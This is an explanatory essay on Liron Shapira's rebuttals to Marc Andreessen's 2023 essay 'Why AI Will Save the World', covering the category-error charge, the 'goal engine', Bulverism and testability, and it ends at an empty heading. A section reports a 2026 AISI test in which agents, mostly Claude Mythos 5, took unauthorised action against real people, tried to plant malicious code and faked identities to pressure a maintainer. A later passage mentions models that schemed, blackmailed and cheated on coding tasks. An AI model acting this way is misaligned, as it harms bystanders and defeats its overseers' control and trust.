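# Liron Shapira's Replies to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

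## What did Andreessen claim, and how did Shapira come to answer him?

On 6 June 2023, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay defending the rapid development of artificial intelligence. At the time, some of the field's pioneers were warning the press about the technology they had helped to build. Andreessen argued that AI would improve nearly everything people care about, and that the fear of it killing humanity came from a confusion. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%, answered him that June and July in two threads on Twitter, now X. They disagree about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

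### Andreessen and the occasion of the essay

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Many in the technology industry still regard his 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World" as prophetic. He also has a lot of money in AI. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from the news outlet The Information cited in a TIME profile of him. It invested hundreds of millions of dollars in companies including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the chatbot company Character.AI. He has since joined the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS.

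In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (29 June 2023), Andreessen gave two reasons for writing the essay. He thought the technology industry owes the public an account of what it is doing, and he was frustrated by what he called a "hysterical freakout" over AI. People could think what they liked, he said, but the freakout had now reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and was leading to demands for new laws. Some of those demands came from inside the industry. On the day the essay came out, Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended that governments license AI systems above a certain level of capability.

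### The promise and the panic

Andreessen's essay is nearly 7,000 words long. It opens by defining AI as mathematics and software that teach computers to understand, synthesise and generate knowledge roughly the way people do. He says it is a computer program like any other, and that people own and control it.

Andreessen bases his case for AI on the benefits of intelligence. Decades of social science, he writes, have found that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from schoolwork and income to health and resolving conflicts. He also credits human intelligence with building civilisation and raising the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. AI can add to that intelligence, he argues, so it can improve everything that intelligence improves. He expects every child to have an infinitely patient AI tutor, and every scientist, artist and head of government to have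 a similar assistant. Productivity and wages would grow faster, and new medicines would arrive sooner. He even expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders with better advice would make fewer terrible decisions. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation.

Andreessen attributes the widespread fear of AI to a moral panic, a spreading public fear out of proportion to the danger that prompts it. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set one off. He grants that many technologies have done harm and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern, but he argues that panic inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly. He then divides the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", an economist's label for sincere reformers and self-interested parties who support the same rules, and says he will consider the arguments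 of both on their merits.

### The first risk: extinction

Five risks follow, and extinction comes first. Andreessen begins with the age of the fear, which he traces from the myth of Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films, and then gives his own view. In the essay the reasoning takes up only a few sentences. He filled in one part of it, the part about evolution, when he spoke to Stratechery. Put together, it goes like this:

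1. AI is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own, use and control. Evolution did not produce it.
2. In living things the drive to fight and dominate comes from evolution. Natural selection is a very long contest in which the stronger organism survives, and it has wired animals, humans among them, for conflict.
3. AI has no such history behind it and is not alive. It therefore has no wants and no goals.
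4. Only something that wants something can decide to kill. The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is therefore a confusion.

Andreessen leaves the first sentence of step 4 unstated, but he needs it to get from the absence of goals to the absence of danger. He calls the confusion a "category error", which means ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have. It would be a category error to say that a toaster resents its owner, and Andreessen writes that AI is no more going to come alive than a toaster is. This charge is stronger than a claim that extinction is unlikely, because an unlikely event can become more likely as machines improve, while a category error remains an error however capable they become.

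Andreessen makes a stronger claim in the essay than in the interview. In the essay he writes: "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you". In the interview he said that a machine has in it "what we design into it" and lacks the inborn drive for conquest that living beings have. This allows that an AI might have goals if people put them there. Shapira's reply on this point is about what it takes for a system to have a goal at all.

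Andreessen's second objection is that the fear of extinction is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He made the same complaint to Stratechery about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thought Bostrom's extrapolations were good thought experiments with no engineering in them. The essay's section on extinction then turns to the motives of people who fear it. That passage drew a charge of Bulverism, the fault of explaining why opponents believe something before showing that they are wrong.

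### The other four risks

The second risk is harm to society, chiefly through hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen uses "alignment" to mean controlling harmful output, which can mislead newcomers because researchers who worry about extinction use it to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. He says the term has passed to people worried about social harms. He accepts that every platform must restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, but he expects governments and activists to keep widening the restrictions once they exist, as he believes they did with social media. He thinks the stakes are higher this time because AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world".

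On jobs, the third risk, Andreessen relies on a textbook economic argument. He argues that a machine that raises productivity lowers prices, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things. The new demand creates new industries, and those industries hire. Wages rise as well, because employers compete for workers who now produce more. He says people who fear mass unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share between humans and machines. He applies the same reasoning to the extreme case in which machines replace all existing human labour. Prices would fall almost to zero, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would take on both people and AI to meet it. If AI replaced those workers too, the cycle would start again.

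The fourth risk is that the owners of AI take all the wealth. Andreessen replies that an owner earns most by selling to as many people as possible, and the largest market is the whole world. He cites Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to develop cheaper models. He says makers of AI were already seeking the widest market, since anyone could use Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard for free. He considers inequality a real problem but blames it on housing, education and health care, the sectors he thinks resist new technology the most.

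The fifth risk is misuse, the only one Andreessen concedes. He says there is "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile states to do harm, but he rejects a ban. He argues that, unlike plutonium, which is hard to obtain, AI is mathematics and code taught in free courses, and that only a world government that controlled every computer could stop it from spreading. He would rely instead on existing criminal law and on using AI for defence.

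So the concession covers harm that people do with AI. It does not change Andreessen's answer on extinction, in which he denies that an AI could decide on its own to kill anyone. Using AI to make a bioweapon would fall under the fifth heading, however many people died.

### China and the closing proposals

After the five risks, Andreessen adds one he calls the greatest, which is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control populations and intends to export that use. His strategy is "We win, they lose," which he borrows from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

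His plan has five parts. Large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not shield them from competition. Start-ups should have the same freedom, and governments should neither help them nor protect incumbents against them. Open-source AI, which anyone may copy and modify, should face no regulatory barriers. Governments and companies should work together on defensive uses of AI, and on older problems such as disease and malnutrition. Finally, the United States and its allies should commit their companies, scientists and governments to the race with China. The plan includes no measure against extinction, which is consistent with his view that this risk is a confusion.

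### Shapira and his P(doom)

Shapira had long been interested in cryptocurrency and AI safety before he read the essay, and both interests set him against Andreessen. He was among the earliest investors in the exchange Coinbase, in 2012, and became an outspoken critic of the crypto industry after selling his stake in 2021, as Futurism's *You've Been Warned* recounts. From 2022 he also criticised a16z's own crypto investments. His day job was chief executive of Relationship Hero, a counselling start-up.

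Shapira's other interest, AI risk, was older. At about 20 he came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, and he met Yudkowsky soon afterwards. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 interview, Shapira says he still agrees with Yudkowsky "on just about everything of import".

He is less confident than Yudkowsky, though, and expresses his confidence as a P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira says in *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* that his P(doom) in December 2023, half a year after the essay, was 50% by 2040. He described this as a ballpark figure that could also be given as 10 to 90%. The range reflects several quite different possible futures, including one in which the world coordinates to stop AI and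 another in which it races ahead and loses control. Anyone making a decision must still combine these into a single number.

Shapira answered the complaint that he had made up his 50% figure by considering a much lower one, 0.01%. He argued that most people can think of enough plausible routes to disaster to find that too low, and that a rough estimate somewhere between the two figures is better than none. The argument works well against extreme confidence, but it does little to show that the probability is 50% rather than, say, 5%.

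By 2026 the figure was still 50%, but the date had moved to 2050. This is a smaller change than it looks, because in 2023 he had already guessed about 60% by 2060, and his margins of error are much wider than the difference. Shapira also defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held, which need not mean that everyone dies. He thought a cleaner definition might be a future that contains less value than the present. He doesn't object to an estimate of 12%, but he calls 0.01% indefensible. Andreessen's argument, if it is sound, implies that the probability of an AI deciding to kill humanity is zero.

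### The threads and what came after

Shapira posted the first thread, of 10 posts, on 22 June 2023, sixteen days after the essay. The second, of 36 posts, followed on 14 July, two weeks after the Stratechery interview. Together they addressed Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals, the way he argued against his opponents, and alignment and human control. A public archive page shows only the opening posts of each thread.

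In 2024 Shapira started Doom Debates, a podcast and YouTube show that comes out once or twice a week. He says he finds well-informed guests, asks them why their P(doom) is not 50% or more, and tries to change their minds. Guests have included Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball.

Shapira brings up Andreessen's arguments in his later work, but no record was found of an episode devoted to the essay. The episode with the closest title in Play Podcasts' list, dated 21 May 2026, is about another a16z partner, Martin Casado, whom Shapira accused of having played down AI's capabilities in 2024. No record was found of Andreessen replying to either thread.

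## Is it a category error to fear that an AI will kill people?

Shapira's thread of 22 June 2023 began by answering the charge of category error. He replied that an AI might or might not overpower humanity, and that both outcomes are logically coherent. Only the thread's opening posts are available, so his fuller argument has to come from a thread he posted six weeks earlier and the debates he has recorded since.

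### What the charge requires

Andreessen linked "category error" in his essay to Wikipedia's article on category mistakes, so he apparently meant the philosophical term and not just "a big mistake". The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the term famous in 1949 with the example of a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Before any question of fact arises, the visitor has misunderstood what kind of thing a university is, taking it for one more building.

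The fear that an AI will kill people is not a category error, because we could check whether it had come true, and a category error leaves nothing to check. If an AI had overpowered humanity, it would run the factories and the weapons, and nobody could switch it off. Anyone still alive could tell whether this had happened. Andreessen came close to conceding the point himself. When Ben Thompson, interviewing him for Stratechery, asked what would change his mind, he replied by asking whether present systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". He was joking, but his question has a factual answer, and a different answer would have counted against his view.

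Shapira's reply rebuts the charge that the fear is incoherent, which removes Andreessen's reason for putting the probability at exactly zero. But a coherent scenario can still be very unlikely, such as a meteorite landing on the White House this afternoon, and the reply doesn't establish whether the probability is 50% or one in a million.

Shapira's reply also shifts the subject slightly. Andreessen said it was confused to think that an AI would *decide* to kill people, and Shapira answered that an AI might *overpower* them. An avalanche can overpower a village without deciding anything. Andreessen could therefore keep the phrase "category error" by granting that AI might cause a catastrophe and objecting only to talk of decisions, but this would not reduce the danger. Shapira still needs to explain how something with no feelings could, unlike an avalanche, steer towards an outcome.

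Andreessen also uses mental words inconsistently. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutors early on, then insists in the section on extinction that AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs called this a bait and switch. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor will behave, whatever goes on inside it. That seems fair, but then "has goals" can also describe how a system behaves.

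### Where would the motive come from?

Andreessen's challenge is a good one even without the phrase "category error". Biologists can explain why animals fight, but nobody has shown how a similar motive would arise in a machine that people build as a tool. On this reading, people who predict hostility have the burden of proof, as they would for any other machine.

In the Stratechery interview, Thompson raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The harm is accidental and requires no hostility. Andreessen thought the story contained a fallacy because it requires an AI clever enough to evade every control and manufacture its own chips, yet so stupid that it cares only about paperclips. He was attacking the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence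 can be combined with almost any goal.

Thompson pointed out that Andreessen's position looked like a version of the orthogonality thesis, since it has AI becoming far more intelligent than people without acquiring a will. Andreessen didn't really answer this. He compared orthogonality to the Marxist theory of false consciousness and moved on. He can consistently claim both that AI has no goals and that any goals it did have would be sensible. But the second claim treats an AI with goals as a possibility, so fearing one may be mistaken but can't be a category error.

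He had one piece of evidence for the second half. He said that anyone could have a moral argument with a chatbot and that the chatbots of 2023 were already very good at it, so it was wrong to imagine a superintelligence incapable of moral reasoning. This shows less than he wanted, because a fraudster may also be excellent at moral reasoning. A conversation about ethics doesn't test whether the reasoning governs conduct, which is what matters.

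Andreessen does not seem to have changed his mind since. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a Hermitix podcast interview (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he explains why AI is "best understood as code", according to the published summary. The description of his later conversation with CSIS assumes that AI will transform the world and turns to who will bear the cost, without mentioning goals.

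### The goal engine

Shapira's answer to the question about motive is that a dangerous AI doesn't need one in Andreessen's sense. In a thread of 10 May 2023, before the essay came out, he described such a system as a general-purpose planner plus a specified goal. He now calls it a "goal engine". The fullest statement comes from Shapira (2026), in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, where he compares an AI to a car. People admire a Porsche for its engine, and nobody builds one that can only drive to the grocery store. The argument goes roughly like this:

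1. A capable AI combines machinery for working out which actions lead to which results with something that sets the result to aim for. These are the engine and the steering.
2. The engine has to be general. An AI facing an opponent who might do anything must be able to work out a response to anything, and the same ability serves good and bad aims equally well.
3. The steering is small by comparison. When ChatGPT refuses to make pornography, Shapira says, the part that refuses is "a relatively tiny module", and the rest is just intelligence.
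4. A small change can therefore redirect the whole system. A programmer might get one minus sign wrong, or a user might strip out the safeguards.
5. Once the engine is powerful enough, a redirected system can defend itself, and people may not get a second try.

In Shapira's argument, an AI doesn't need to be alive, feel anything or hate people to kill them. He imagines one that sets out to spread through the galaxy and uses the Earth as a factory for making probes. The factory runs best at 300 degrees Celsius, and everyone dies of the heat. Andreessen asks where the wish to kill would come from, but the AI in this example kills everyone without wishing to.

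The AI still has a goal, though, and somebody or something had to put it there. Andreessen reassures readers that a machine contains what people design into it. That is a good argument if the designers reliably know what they have put in, but Shapira thinks they don't, because companies train these systems without understanding much of what goes on inside them.

### A chess program

A chess program is a simple example of a machine that acts to win without being alive. It lists its legal moves and the opponent's possible replies, then scores each resulting position. A move's guaranteed score is the score after the opponent's most damaging reply, and the program chooses the move with the highest guaranteed score. In the simplified position below, the opponent has two replies to each move. A pawn counts as 1 point, a queen as 9 and checkmate as 1,000.

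| Move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Guaranteed score | Guaranteed score with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn, exposing the queen | −8 | +1 | −8 | −1 |
| Make a quiet move | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sacrifice a rook to force mate | +1,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |

When a chess program sacrifices a rook and goes on to checkmate its opponent, it is natural to say that it gave up the rook *in order to* win. This description is useful because it lets us predict what the program will do in positions nobody has seen before. The description "It is only mathematics and code" is also true, but it doesn't help anyone beat the program.

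The last column shows what Shapira means by "engine" and "steering". If you reverse the sign of every score, which can take just one character of code, and leave the rest of the code alone, the program takes the pawn and puts its queen at risk. It now plays to lose, with the same skill as before.

The comparison with a general system fails in at least two ways, which have opposite implications for how dangerous the general system is. A chess program can only choose among legal chess moves, so it can't bribe its opponent or stop anyone from unplugging the computer. A general AI agent acts in the same world as people, so its options include doing things to them, which makes it more dangerous than the chess example suggests.

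The other difference is that a programmer wrote the chess program's scoring rule and can read it. Nobody writes down the goal of a system like ChatGPT in this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and whatever works like a goal is spread somewhere among them. This makes it easier to end up with the wrong goal by accident. But it also weakens Shapira's picture of the goal as a steering wheel, since the goal may not be a separate part that can be changed on its own.

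### Israetel's objections

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and entrepreneur who also talks about the future of AI, challenged this part of the argument. He is an unusual opponent for Shapira because he accepts most of what Andreessen denies. He thinks AI is conscious, that companies give it goals, and that by about 2040 it will be able to kill everyone if it wants to. Yet he described his P(doom) as a "bunch of zeros repeating".

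Israetel's main objection is that an AI's steering seems to draw on the same understanding as everything else it does, rather than sitting in a thin layer on top. His evidence is that ChatGPT will refuse a request and also explain the legal and commercial reasons for refusing. He argues that a superintelligence whose steering had its sign reversed would notice that its behaviour had stopped making sense and ask whether anyone had intended it. He says people do this all the time. A thirsty traveller in a customs queue, for example, doesn't run past the guards to reach a drinking fountain. Like Andreessen, he thinks it is contradictory to imagine a mind that understands everything except its own mistake.

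Shapira replied that "the right thing" is itself a matter of steering. A serial killer can stop and ask himself whether he should really be strangling someone, and conclude that he should. This seems correct. A system can understand what people intended without acting on it, and the reversed chess program would not play better if it could also describe good chess. But Israetel's point about the depth of the guardrails doesn't depend on equating understanding with acting. If training builds concern for what people meant into the way a system plans, a single slip is less likely to remove it. Shapira counters that users already strip the safeguards from AI models whose internal numbers are public. That is decent evidence about present models, though those users remove the safeguards on purpose rather than by accident.

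One of Shapira's listeners, a caller known as Williawa, made a similar complaint in May 2026 in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. Williawa, who also puts the chance of doom at about even, said the goal engine sounded like an argument about misuse, in which somebody steals a good AI and gives it a bad goal. Yudkowsky argues instead that developers won't manage to give an AI a good goal in the first place, a problem researchers call inner alignment. Shapira granted that most people find the goal engine unpersuasive, but said it had convinced him when he read about it in "Steering Systems", a post on the forum LessWrong. He also agrees with Yudkowsky about inner alignment, and sees the two arguments as describing separate ways to fail.

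Williawa's version answers Andreessen better. In it, the bad goal comes from training, which produces a goal nobody chose before any thief or typing error is involved. The argument also doesn't depend on a detachable steering wheel.

### Casado and the meaning of intelligence

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, has a different objection: AI will never be powerful enough to matter. Shapira answered him in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, a 2024 episode that he reissued in 2026. Casado regards AI as statistical models and simulation. He argued that a language model returns something like the average response in its data. Such averages are of limited use, in his view, because the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most of the new situations a system meets are rare exceptions. He also argued that a computer can't solve this problem by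 calculation, because "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe".

Shapira prefers to define intelligence by results, as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in an enormous space of options. In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead five moves by each side means 35 to the power of 10, or nearly three quadrillion, sequences. Almost all of them are bad, but a strong program finds one of the few good ones without checking every sequence. This definition matters to the argument with Andreessen because it doesn't mention life or feeling, so a machine can be highly intelligent in this sense without having either.

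Both a16z partners argue from how AI works. Andreessen told Stratechery that AI is lots of matrix multiplication and linear algebra. Casado called it "kernel smoothing", a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging nearby data. Shapira objected that a neural network's layers are not linear, so stacking them produces something quite unlike ordinary linear algebra. He is right, but even a completely accurate description of the mechanism would not be enough to determine what the system can do.

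In May 2026, as Shapira discussed on his livestream, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This counts against the idea that an AI gives the average response, since no average of existing answers would contain the disproof. However, a model can disprove a conjecture because somebody asked it to, so the result doesn't affect Andreessen's claim about goals.

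### The Mythos 5 test

A test in July 2026 bears on that claim more directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. It ran the challenge 122 times. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

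In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI said it had not previously seen unprompted "deception of this severity" against a real person. The attempts failed, and AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports no known real-world harm.

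This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning a goal, because the agent took a series of steps that make sense only as ways of completing its task. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* adds that in some runs the agent went straight for the harmful route even though it had instructions for solving the challenge as intended. If a goal-directed system is one that selects actions by how well they bring about some outcome, then this agent was goal-directed even though it was no more alive than a toaster, and "it doesn't have goals" is false of it.

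Andreessen's milder claim, that a machine has in it what people design into it, fits this case better, but still not well. People gave the AI its goal, but nobody supplied the fake identities, and the institute had not asked it to deceive a real person. Shapira's argument predicts this pattern, in which an AI given an ordinary task harms a bystander without any hostility.

The test doesn't show that Mythos 5 has lasting aims of its own or would pursue anything once the task was over, let alone that it wants to kill. The model was also not in ordinary use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers it only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work. The agent may also have been playing a part. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI said it did not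 know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

According to Engadget, Anthropic was working with the institute to clarify what the model had understood. If the model believed the whole scenario was fictional, that would matter for predicting how it might treat people it knew were real. It would still have a goal, since an agent in a fictional test has to choose its actions by whether they complete the task.

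## Did the essay answer its opponents' arguments or attack their motives?

In his thread of 14 July 2023, Shapira granted that Andreessen was entitled to call AI safe, but he thought the essay's way of arguing for it fell below the standards of discourse. His first charge was Bulverism. The surviving posts don't include the others.

C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s. He imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The boy's mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. She may be right about why he says it, but that has no bearing on whether his claim is true.

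### The order of the argument

The charge of attacking motives best fits the essay's section on extinction. Andreessen gives about 140 words there to his own view, that AI is not alive and so has no goals. He then calls the opposing view non-scientific and uses more than 500 words to question his opponents' motives, which he says he would "normally not do".

Andreessen does give an argument before he turns to motives, so strictly speaking this isn't pure Bulverism. He also anticipates the complaint just before the section on extinction, where he writes that it isn't enough to identify the actors and "impugn their motives", and promises to consider their arguments on the merits. But the argument he then gives is his own. The only reasoning he attributes to the other side is that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, so the world must take precautions. He never mentions their view that a machine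 can have a goal without being alive.

Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor, rejects Shapira's conclusion but noticed the same gap in Andreessen's essay, so his criticism doesn't come from a fear of extinction. In his notes on the essay, Jacobs says he doesn't think there is "any plausible scenario in which AI kills us all", but he still concludes that Andreessen never seriously addressed the question and just called people names. That is slightly unfair to the 140 words Andreessen spent on it, and Jacobs does some name-calling himself when he calls Andreessen dishonest and asks readers whether they want such a person as an AI overlord.

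Andreessen could reply that he was writing for the public. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) describe the essay as an effort to dispel fears about AI's risks, "both real and imagined". A popular essay can leave out the technical literature, but this one could have summarized the opposing case in less space than it gave to the Manson Family.

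### The history of panics

Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic before he discusses any of the risks. The label fits only if the fear is exaggerated, which nobody can know without knowing how big the danger is. He grants that a panic may start from "a legitimate concern", but he never says which part of the concern about extinction is legitimate.

His list of past panics works better as a forecast. If people predicted disaster from every important technology and were nearly always wrong, the next such prediction deserves some scepticism before anyone looks at the details. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology, as evidence. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and if so, where those people are in the archive. That is the right question, because we can't learn how often warnings fail from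 a collection of failed ones. Public-health experts correctly warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s.

People worried about AI can also pick the history that suits them. *AI #21*, a roundup of AI news from July 2023, quotes Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, answering people who demand "extraordinary" evidence for extinction. Critch says extinction is the ordinary fate of a species, since about 99.9% of all species have died out. But that figure covers the whole history of life. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in any given century is about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, which is the estimate Shapira calls indefensible. Critch's case depends on his other claim, that AI will run at least a hundred times faster than people.

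### Who is paid to say what

The passage on Baptists and bootleggers is the strongest of the disputed passages, and it isn't Bulverism, because it doesn't depend on the Baptists being wrong. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. He expects AI rules to protect a few approved companies from competition in the same way, "even when the Baptists are right". Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes a milder version of the argument, in which people come to their fears in good faith and others exploit them.

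This is a good reason to write rules carefully and to be wary of rules that large companies ask for. It has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since a cartel can profit from a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. Andreessen evidently thought the point was central. When he answered critics on Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, the conversation covered bootleggers and Prohibition before the benefits of AI.

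Andreessen defines a bootlegger as someone who profits when regulation shuts out competitors, as the head of a large AI company might. He then stretches the term to include researchers on salaries or grants, who have no competitors to shut out, and says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". He links to a page about a Stanford report as an example of universities paying people to attack AI. Jacobs followed the link and writes that people who already worked at Stanford had looked into AI's benefits and dangers, and had found many benefits and some causes for concern.

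Experts' pay matters when they ask to be believed on their word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and then an expert says that it is. If independent experts would say so 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to about 31%. If the expert's job depends on sounding the alarm, those figures might be 95% and 90%, and the estimate should rise only to about 10.5%.

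But it shouldn't fall below 10%. Learning that a witness is biased returns the reader to their starting estimate, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. A reader can check the steps of an argument without trusting whoever wrote it. Few people can check every step in a technical field, so most rely partly on testimony, and Andreessen is entitled to ask who is paying for it. He would have to ask the same about AI investors, including himself.

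People's financial interests also predict their opinions less well than Andreessen implies. Point Nine, another venture firm that invests in AI start-ups, published a rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, that agrees completely with him about AI's benefits but objects to the argument that follows.

Some of the people warning about AI were building or funding it themselves. Andreessen compares them to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, and suggests that they confess guilt to claim credit. He advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". That's a fair test, but by that test Geoffrey Hinton's warning should count for more, because Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. One of Andreessen's own links leads to a New York Times story about him.

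### The cult

Andreessen's last explanation is that concern about AI risk has become a cult. He mentions the Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, then quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, inserting AI in square brackets. The fit isn't close, since he has to use "AI bans" both as the dramatic event that changes the world and as the purified world that follows. With as many insertions, the definition would also fit his own essay, in which he looks forward to a "material utopia" and calls developing AI a moral obligation.

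Andreessen supports the comparison by saying that these people are "already calling for physical violence". His link on airstrikes goes to a TIME article in which Yudkowsky argued that governments should agree to ban large AI training runs and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. That is a proposal for states to enforce a treaty, which is quite different from the Manson Family's murders, though many readers will find it reckless. Shapira was still complaining in 2026 that people mischaracterise it. Jacobs finds Yudkowsky very strange, and objects that Andreessen's essay treats him as typical.

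Discussing whether opponents argue in good faith can serve a legitimate purpose. According to *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018), an essay on how disagreements go wrong, the proper purpose is to tell people whom it isn't worth debating, such as creationists. Andreessen uses the cult passage this way, to tell lawmakers that they can ignore a group of people. To justify that, he would have to quote some of the group's arguments and show that it argues badly.

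Four months after the essay, Andreessen was more polite about his opponents but just as harsh about their ideas. In a manifesto that 404 Media reported on, he wrote that his enemies were "not bad people" and blamed bad ideas instead. He listed "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" and called impeding AI "a form of murder".

### What is the testable hypothesis?

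Andreessen's most serious challenge to his opponents is his demand for a testable hypothesis and a way to tell when AI is entering a "danger zone". He says the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!" The surviving part of Shapira's thread contains no reply to this challenge.

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is hard to reconcile with his claim that the fear of AI killing humanity is a category error. If the fear were only a confusion, there would be nothing to test. By asking for a test, he treats it as a claim that evidence could support.

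People can test some of the steps that would lead to extinction, even though waiting for extinction is not a useful test of the prediction. One such step is that a capable AI, given an ordinary task, will sometimes act against bystanders without being told to. The UK institute's test of Mythos 5 could have counted against this claim but instead supported it.

A stronger version of the complaint is that people who fear AI count bad behaviour as evidence of danger but don't count good behaviour as evidence of safety, because they think a clever system would behave well while being watched. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a later critique of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, calls their case "functionally unfalsifiable". It lists the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer, including one AI model that schemed and blackmailed, and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks.

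Probability theory limits how one-sided anyone can be about such evidence. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose someone puts the danger at 50%, thinks it 80% likely that a test will find misbehaviour, and would then raise their estimate to 60%. If *x* is their estimate after a clean test:

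0.5 = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × *x*, so *x* = 0.1

After a clean test they must drop to 10%. Someone who thought misbehaviour had only a 10% chance of happening, however, could go up to 90% on seeing it and drop only to about 46% after a clean test. So it can be reasonable to learn more from a bad result than from a good one. But people who say they expected the misbehaviour all along can't also say it taught them a great deal, and anyone who would ignore a clean test must also ignore a bad one.

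The same demand applies to the claim that AI is safe, and Andreessen doesn't meet it either. Years of harmless chatbots wouldn't settle the matter, because many of those who fear AI expect the danger from much more capable systems. A catastrophe would refute him, but too late to help. He has since made a claim that is easier to check and doesn't depend on any theory of why doomers believe what they do. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his view that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, given the messy reality of eight billion people.

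Andreessen could say that whoever wants to restrict something bears the burden of proof. In a 2023 conversation with the investor Joe Lonsdale, he asked why people assume that superintelligence will turn evil. According to Lonsdale's summary, they also discussed how innovation has been held back by the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until it is shown to be safe. It is reasonable to want much stronger evidence before bombing a data centre than before requiring a safety test. But in the essay Andreessen doesn't consider any modest precaution against extinction, and he asks for no evidence of safety before companies build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

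The other side found Andreessen's question about the danger zone the hardest to answer. In the same month as Shapira's thread, a writer worried about AI discussed it in *AI #21* with Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI. The writer feared that researchers would not know when they had started testing dangerous systems. Leike replied that this was something they would "need to solve soon anyway", but the writer doubted that a solution existed. So people on the worried side took the question seriously and had no answer. That counts against anyone who claims to know where the danger begins, but it is hardly a reason to develop AI faster.

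### Shapira's own posts

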